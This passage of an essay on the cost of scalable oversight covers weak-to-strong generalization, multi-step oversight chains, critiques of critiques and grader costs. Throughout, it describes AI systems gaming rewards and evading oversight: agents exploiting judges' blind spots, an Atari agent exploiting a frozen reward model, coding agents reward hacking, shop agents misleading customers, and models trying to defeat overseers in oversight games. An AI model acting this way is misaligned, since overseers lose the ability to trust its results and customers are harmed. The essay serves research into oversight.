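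Burns and colleagues also tested whether several small steps work better than one large one. Each model labeled data for the next larger one, with two models between the weakest and the strongest. This helped considerably on chess puzzles, where large gaps between models had been a problem. In preliminary tests, it helped only a little on language tasks and not at all in reward modeling. *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024) tested a chain from a weak model through GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o mini. The middle model somewhat reduced the last one's loss of accuracy, but the weak model's answers still did too much damage.

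*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) gives a theoretical reason. Training a strong model briefly on weak labels mixes its earlier training with the labels. Both are biased, and mixing them generally doesn't converge on the right answer.

Discarding most of the doubtful labels gave a better result. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to predict from a teacher's internal activations whether the teacher's answer was correct, and kept only the highest-scoring answers. On multiple-choice questions about general knowledge and science, the teacher was right about 53 percent of the time, but 98 percent of the labels that passed the filter were correct. A student with 14 billion parameters, more than 20 times as many as its teacher, scored 87.1 percent after training on the filtered labels, compared with 86.0 percent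 after training on unfiltered labels and 87.0 percent after training on correct ones. When each student was used as the next teacher, the gains grew along the chain.

Filtering adds very little compute, since the small network reads activations that the teacher produces anyway, but the network needs labeled examples to learn from. A filter trained on one set of multiple-choice questions worked on others but got worse when the format changed, for example to chess. If every helper has a new kind of job, each filter may need new labeled examples, so the amount of labeling could grow with the number of helpers. The filter also tends to keep the easier questions. That's fine for a student that generalizes from them, but an agent that learns to exploit its judge will look for the cases the filter left out.

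The value of a is probably higher in a chain of helpers than in most of these experiments, where it appears to be below 1 because the students ended up better than their teachers. Each student answered a fixed set of questions, and no agent was learning to produce whatever its teacher misjudged. Such learning can matter a great deal, as it did when the Atari agent found loopholes in a frozen reward model. Nobody has measured how much higher a would be in a chain of helpers.

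### Success over several steps

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, assume that a single failure ruins the whole chain. At each step, a trusted overseer faces a somewhat more capable model that tries to defeat oversight. If the overseer succeeds, the more capable model becomes the trusted overseer for the next step. The chance that the chain works is therefore the product of the chances at each step. With five steps that each succeed 98 percent of the time, the chain works about 90 percent of the time. For small failure rates, the result is almost the same as when errors pass on unchanged.

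More steps make each one easier, because the two models are closer in ability, but they also add chances to fail. To find the best number, Engels and colleagues use Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a player rated 400 points below an opponent wins about one game in eleven. Each model has a rating for general ability, taken from a public ranking of chatbots, and separate ratings for how well it oversees and how well it evades oversight. If every point of general ability adds one point to both skills, the chance of success is

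[1 + 10^((g/n − b)/400)]^(−n)

Here g is the gap in general ability between the first overseer and the final model, n is the number of steps, and b is the overseer's advantage over an opponent of equal general ability. The table applies the formula to a gap of 400 points.

| Overseer's advantage at equal ability | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 6% | 3% | 1% |
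| 400 points | 50% | 58% | 56% | 48% |
| 800 points | 91% | 94% | 94% | 92% |

If the overseer has no advantage, one step is best. Engels and colleagues prove this for b = 0 and for when the overseer has an extreme disadvantage, and their numerical results agree for the cases in between. Extra levels would then only raise the cost and lower the chance of success.

If the overseer's advantage is very large, the best number of steps approaches (g × ln 10) ÷ 400, or about one step for every 174 points. That is 2.3 steps for a gap of 400 points and 8.6 for a gap of 1,500, or two and nine in whole numbers. The formula holds only when both skills rise point for point with general ability, in which case the number of levels grows in proportion to the gap. An overhead that doubled with every level would be 256 times as large at nine levels as at one.

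The researchers also had language models play four games that stand in for oversight: Mafia, Debate, Backdoor Code and Wargames. From the results, they estimated the chance of success at a 400-point gap with the best number of steps. The estimates were 51.7 percent for Debate, 13.5 percent for Mafia, 10 percent for Backdoor Code and 9.4 percent for Wargames. The figure for Debate is barely better than chance, since a judge who guesses is right half the time. The estimates generally fall further at larger gaps.

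These estimates are less certain than their decimal places make them look. Engels and colleagues tested only single steps and calculated the rest, and they note that links between the steps could compound or reduce errors. The models they tested spanned only 274 points of general ability, so a 400-point gap is outside the range of their data. They also prompted the overseers for their role but didn't train them for it. CriticGPT's specialized training improved its performance on inserted bugs about as much as using 30 times the pretraining compute would have, so trained helpers could do much better.

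The analysis leaves out the cost of training a helper for each step. With an advantage of 800 points, the second step raises the chance of success from 91 to 94 percent. That makes two steps the best choice if cost is ignored, but a developer might reasonably stop at one rather than train another helper for three percentage points. A developer also cannot repeat a chain with a 10 percent chance of success until it works, because recognizing the successful attempt would require the reliable overseer that the chain was supposed to produce.

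### How deep a task goes

Engels and colleagues derive the number of levels from a gap in ability, while Leike and colleagues relate it to the structure of the task by analogy with logic. With one helper, the task has the form ∃x∀y φ(x, y), where the quantifiers ∃ and ∀ mean "there is" and "for every", and φ is the person's check. A chain of depth 3 corresponds to ∃x∀y∃z φ(x, y, z), which means that there is a plan x such that every objection y has an answer z that satisfies the person. A chain of depth k can therefore aim at problems with k alternating quantifiers.

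Leike and colleagues observe that basically every formal statement mathematicians care about needs only a finite number of quantifier alternations, and they take this as a sign that recursive reward modeling could cover a very general range of tasks. That number can still be large. "White can force checkmate in three moves" takes five quantifiers, because there must be a first move such that, for every reply, there is a second move, and so on, and the same statement for 20 moves takes 39.

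The comments under Vika's *New safety research agenda* (2018) show a limit of the analogy. One reader asked how it applies to an agent that computes 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 by splitting it into two smaller sums. Leike answered that the example seemed to come from a different method, since recursive reward modeling splits up only the evaluation of an agent's work. The number of quantifiers depends on the number of rounds of proposal and objection, so a longer sum doesn't need more quantifiers.

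Christiano called the analogy loose, because training doesn't find the best possible action at each step. "For every y" requires a plan to survive every possible objection, but a trained helper raises only the objections it finds. If it overlooks a fatal weakness in one bad plan out of ten, those plans pass. The analogy describes what a chain of perfect agents could reach, not the errors or training costs of real ones. It also assumes that the person can apply φ quickly after seeing the plan and the objections, which isn't true of arguments whose flaws no judge can locate.

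Longer inputs can require more levels even when the number of rounds of objection stays the same. In Wu and colleagues' book summaries, each layer combined roughly ten summaries from the layer below, so a text ten times as long would need about one more layer. A text a thousand times as long would need about three more, and an overhead that doubled with each level would rise only eightfold. In checkmate problems, by contrast, each extra move adds two quantifiers, so the same doubling would multiply the overhead by four per move. Whether a compounding overhead is practical therefore depends on how quickly harder tasks add levels, which is unknown for most of the work a developer would want done, such as research or running a business.

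### Critiques of critiques

An extra level is worth adding only if it makes the person's judgement easier. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested whether judging a critique is easier than judging the answer, and whether judging a critique of critiques is easier still. They gave 32 people with bachelor's degrees multiple-choice questions from Chinese exams, with 64 questions per test.

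Some participants answered a question and explained their reasoning. Others read two of these answers, wrote a critique and chose their own answer. At the next stage, participants read two critiques along with the original answers and chose an answer. On two of the five tests, the researchers added a third round of critique.

| What participants did | Math: correct | Math: minutes | English: correct | English: minutes |
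|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answered the question | 66% | 14.6 | 49% | 18.4 |
| Judged two answers | 83% | 14.6 | 58% | 17.0 |
| Judged two critiques | 91% | 15.5 | 61% | 15.8 |
| Judged two critiques of critiques | 94% | 14.1 | 67% | 14.2 |

Accuracy rose at every stage, and the time per judgement stayed about the same or fell, even though participants had more to read. That supports the hope that a person's work doesn't grow with depth. But later judgements also depend on more work by other people. One judgement in the last row requires two answers, two critiques and two critiques of critiques, so it takes about seven times the effort of a single answer. When the researchers spent the same effort on majority votes at the earlier stages, the best vote was right 91 percent of the time in math and 63 percent in English. The third round's advantage over voting with equal effort is therefore about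 three or four percentage points, or two to three questions out of 64.

This effort grows by only two pieces of work per level, which is encouraging for the overhead. One critique takes about three pieces of work, counting the two answers it discusses. The next level takes five and the one after that seven, because all the critiques discuss the same two answers. If every critique needed a fresh pair, the totals would be three, seven and fifteen, roughly doubling with each level.

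In a second experiment, the same participants judged AI models' work on harder exams, where the models did better than the participants alone. Two versions of the language model Qwen2.5, with 7 and 72 billion parameters, wrote the answers and critiques, and the participants made only the final judgement. The table shows how often that judgement was correct.

| Exam and model | Unaided | Judging answers | Judging critiques | Judging critiques of critiques |
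|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math, smaller model | 44% | 53% | 56% | 55% |
| Math, larger model | 44% | 69% | 70% | 66% |
| English, smaller model | 34% | 59% | 67% | 64% |
| English, larger model | 34% | 67% | 64% | 72% |

People's accuracy improved most when they were shown the model's answers. Going from critiques to critiques of critiques lowered accuracy in three of the four cases. If these tests also had 64 questions, each drop is only one to three questions and could easily be chance. But this is the setting closest to recursive reward modeling, and the results give a developer little reason to pay for the last level. In two cases people did slightly worse than if they had accepted the model's latest answers.

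Wen and colleagues left out questions that a model always got right or always got wrong, so their experiment couldn't show whether people catch the mistakes a model makes every time. Those mistakes are the most likely to go uncorrected in a chain of helpers built from that model.

In their tests without people, Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters judged its own answers to difficult questions. When it saw one right and one wrong answer, it chose correctly 56 percent of the time. When both were wrong, it gave the right answer 1 percent of the time. Two further rounds of critique barely changed either figure. Google's Gemma 2, with 9 billion parameters, gave the right answer 14 percent of the time when it first judged two wrong answers, but only 3 percent of the time when it had two wrong inputs in the third round. Both are small models that had no special training as critics, and current ones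 may well do better. But if a model's mistakes are this consistent, adding another level of the same model won't remove them. The developer then has to pay for a helper that makes different mistakes, or for people who can judge the answer themselves.

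## What a developer without the helpers pays instead

Training competitiveness depends on how much more a developer pays than its rivals, so an overhead is a disadvantage only to the extent that its rivals avoid it. The 25 percent in the earlier examples compares a chain of helpers with a free reward signal, which few rivals have. If a rival's reward signal adds 15 percent to the cost of training its agent, the developer with helpers pays 1.25 ÷ 1.15 times as much as the rival, or about 9 percent more.

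How much a rival without the helpers pays depends on the task. The table uses an assumed overhead of 25 percent for the helper chain on every task, and invented figures for the rival.

| Task | What the rival trains on | Rival's overhead | Extra cost of using helpers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A machine can check the result, as in fixing a bug | Tests | 1% | 24% |
| Nobody can judge the result unaided, as in long research projects | A signal it has to buy | 20% | 4% |
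| A cheap signal exists but misleads, as in running a shop | This month's sales | 1% | 24% |

Helpers add the same 24 percent to the cost of the bug fixer and the shop agent. Without them, the rival's bug fixer still does what the customer wanted, but its shop agent may have learned to make refunds hard to find.

### Results a machine can check

If a program can tell a good result from a bad one, a developer without the helpers uses an outcome-based reward. The program can compare a math answer with a known one, run tests on code, or look for a required fact, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of reinforcement learning for language models.

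A program that computes rewards takes very little time to run. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) reports that in the first stage of reinforcement learning for two Cantonese language models, computing the rewards over 150 training steps took about 11 seconds (0.003 hours), or roughly 0.1 percent of the training time. A helper that read and criticized each attempt would only add to the cost of training.

A developer that has helpers can still train its bug fixer on tests, as other developers do, and save the helpers for work that tests can't cover. That work includes judging some aspects of code quality, since some solutions that pass the same tests are better engineered than others.

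### The cost of building the tests

Someone still has to build the environment in which the program checks the agent's work. An environment is the software an agent acts in while it trains, such as a copy of a shopping site, and each task in it comes with instructions and a grader. For a newsletter published by Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and at startups that sell environments, and several put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000. A high-quality copy of a complex product like Slack can cost around $300,000. Simpler copies of websites cost about $20,000 each, and SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI has bought hundreds, which comes to several million dollars.

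Barber and Denain cite an estimate by Mechanize, an environment company, that developers spend about $2,400 on compute for each task. Buying the task adds another 8 to 83 percent. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* argues that spending much less than $500 on a task is inefficient, because a poor task wastes the compute spent on it. The company has an interest in that conclusion, and estimates of the compute vary widely. A post on Redwood Research's blog suggests $10 to $1,000 for a hard software task, with 100 to 1,000 attempts. A commenter thought the dollar figure was 10 to 100 times too low.

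At 100 to 1,000 attempts per task, these prices come to between 20 cents and $20 per attempt. The earlier examples used an assumed price of $5 per human judgement, so an expensive task that the agent attempts only 100 times can cost more than having a person judge every attempt. Using the task in several training runs lowers the cost per attempt.

The totals are large but small compared with spending on compute. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year, and a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research and development compute in 2026. The first figure is about 5 percent of the second, but Anthropic's own percentage would be higher because it is smaller than OpenAI. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) reports an estimate that the six largest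 Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with American data-labeling firms, but gives no separate figure for environments.

Even when people use helpers to judge an agent, the agent needs environments to train in. Its developer therefore still pays for many of the same environments and avoids only the cost of the graders.

### Graders that read the work

No program can check whether a long report is fair or a story is good, so developers increasingly use language models to grade such work. *Efficient Resource-Shiftable RL Post-training with Generative Rewards* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes graders that write out their reasoning about a response before scoring it, and lists DeepSeek-R1, GLM-5 and Kimi-K3 among the models whose developers have adopted this method. Grading this way requires running a full language model, which takes up GPUs that the agent's own training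 also needs.

Frontier developers appear not to have published what share of their reinforcement learning compute goes to grading. Figures from smaller projects vary widely. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) estimates the hardware needed to train a large agent. The other figures in the table come from experiments on video models (*StageBreaker*, 2026), a language model trained on several kinds of task (*RLAR*, 2026), and an agent that acts as a caregiver (*Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, 2026).

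| Source | Model in training | Grader | GPUs set aside for grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* | 70 billion parameters | Language model | 4 of 40 |
| *StageBreaker* | Video model | Reward model | 2 of 6 |
| *RLAR* | 8 billion parameters | Several reward models | 8 of 16 |
| *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* | 9 billion parameters | Language model, 397 billion parameters | 8 of 16 |

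These shares overstate how much GPU time grading uses, because the GPUs set aside for it are often idle. In the video experiment, the two grading GPUs are busy for 36 percent of each step, so grading takes about 12 percent of all GPU time. Zhao and colleagues' system moves GPUs between grading and training as needed, and processed 1.5 to 2 times as much work as fixed arrangements on the same hardware. A developer could run helpers on such a system too.

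Generating the agent's attempts usually takes most of the training time. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) gives measurements from 49 percent to over 90 percent of each training step, with the rest going to grading and updating the model. Some reports omit the compute used for grading. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports about 11,300 GPU-hours for training the model, excluding the language models that judged it.

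Good graders may not need to be large. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer science questions, using graders that checked each answer against a list of weighted criteria. They compared an 8-billion-parameter grader that wrote out its verdicts with a 1.7-billion-parameter model that had a small classifier reading its internal activations. The model trained with the smaller grader scored 0.643 out of 1, while the one trained with the larger grader scored 0.594. The larger grader also took 10.7 times as much grading time. If commercial graders keep getting cheaper, the helper chain's disadvantage will grow unless helpers get cheaper too.

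### 722 mathematical manuscripts

Machines can check some mathematical results, while others need a human reader. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems and form 372 families of related results. The average result took about as much compute as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

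Some come with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 percent of the main results had one by late November. OpenAI concedes that results without a Lean proof may contain errors. It withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error, and revised 14 others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the proofs to be right or fixable, but some to contain potentially serious errors.

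Checking a proof by machine can take much less time than finding it. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the model's earlier solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid motion, took 88 hours to develop and another 17, or about 19 percent more, to formalize and verify. But Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team at Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written paper. The team's leader, Anders Hansen, thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, but somebody still had to read both versions to discover that they differ.

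The manuscripts without a Lean proof, about 216 if each family has one main result, need much more reading. At the $2,000 assumed earlier for an expert's review, reading them all would cost about $430,000, which OpenAI could easily afford. Training a model on expert verdicts would cost far more. Eight attempts at each of 4,000 problems make 32,000 proofs, and reviewing them would cost $64 million for a single pass through the problems. The mathematician Terence Tao made the same point about long proofs in 2025, as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*: "You can't hire enough humans to grade those." A rival therefore has to get its training signal without human reviewers, either by training a model to check proofs, as DeepSeek did, or by having its model write them in Lean.

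A developer can leave finished results for other people to read. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof. According to Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026), an independent advisory group of mathematicians has asked for money to help researchers understand such results, and OpenAI says it will fund workshops and conferences. During training, a developer can't wait for volunteers, because each attempt must be scored before the model can learn from it.

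### Signals that are cheap and wrong

Developers are most tempted to skip the helpers when a cheap signal looks good enough. A shop's payment system records sales for free, and chatbot users rate answers without pay. An agent trained on monthly sales could learn to push customers into subscriptions they don't understand. A developer whose helpers catch this pays more for training and gets an agent that sells less this month. Christiano would count both the extra training cost and the lost sales as overhead. A rival's agent trained without helpers looks better in any comparison based on sales, perhaps for years, and its customers bear much of the cost.

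The closest experimental evidence involves a misleading grader instead of misleading sales figures. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports training a 4-billion-parameter model against graders of the same size and measuring its quality with a separate Elo rating. With a trained grader that reasoned before scoring, the model's rating peaked at 803 and then fell to 501. At that point, a model trained with an off-the-shelf grader had a rating of 542. A developer who looked only at the grader's scores could easily miss such a decline. The decline isn't inevitable, though, since a trained grader that answered without reasoning kept its advantage over the off-the-shelf version throughout.

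Developers do pay to correct signals that mislead them about the task itself. Barber and Denain's interviewees said the most important quality of an environment is that it resists reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without solving the task. A coding agent might look up the finished solution in later versions of the code, and preventing such tricks takes many iterations. Developers may have less reason to correct a shop agent that confuses customers, because it may be quite profitable, while a coding agent that cheats is useless to the company that bought it.

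### Whether helpers count as an alignment tax

Since developers already spend heavily on graders, spending on helpers could count as ordinary capability spending. An agent can't learn to do research unless something evaluates its work, whether or not its developer cares about alignment. DeepSeek paid experts to help train a proof checker because it wanted better proofs. On this view, the alignment tax is only the extra cost of the helper chain over the cost of the graders a rival would buy anyway.

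However, developers build commercial graders to raise scores, while a helper has to catch what people would object to. Xie and colleagues took the labels for their graders from another language model, GPT-4o. When they checked 600 of these labels by hand, they agreed with about 91 percent, weighted by importance. That is good agreement, but they disagreed mostly about qualities like completeness, specificity and clarity, which a helper for novels or research would mainly deal with. Zhao and colleagues' system keeps its grader frozen while the agent trains, so the developer doesn't have to keep updating it, but the agent has a fixed target in which to find loopholes.

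The mathematical manuscripts also show that a correct text can still fail to give readers what they want. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University described some of them as AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. A Lean proof of the same result would not make the text more readable.

Part of a helper's cost can be capability spending and part of it alignment tax. Suppose seven tenths of the chain's 25 percent overhead goes to catching mistakes that lose the shop money, such as wrong prices and late deliveries. A rival would probably pay for that part too, an overhead of 17.5 percent. The developer with the full chain then pays 1.25 ÷ 1.175 times as much as the rival, so the alignment tax is about 6 percent. The other three tenths of the overhead goes to checks that earn the shop nothing, such as whether customers understand what they are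 signing up for, so a developer in a hurry would cut those first.

Commercial spending probably offsets less of the cost of a deep chain than of a shallow one. Most of these projects use one layer of graders, and DeepSeek used two, with the second checking the first. A rival has little reason to pay for a third level while the first two still raise its scores, or to keep updating graders whose mistakes its customers don't notice. A developer that needs a third level or updated graders for alignment would have to pay for them itself.
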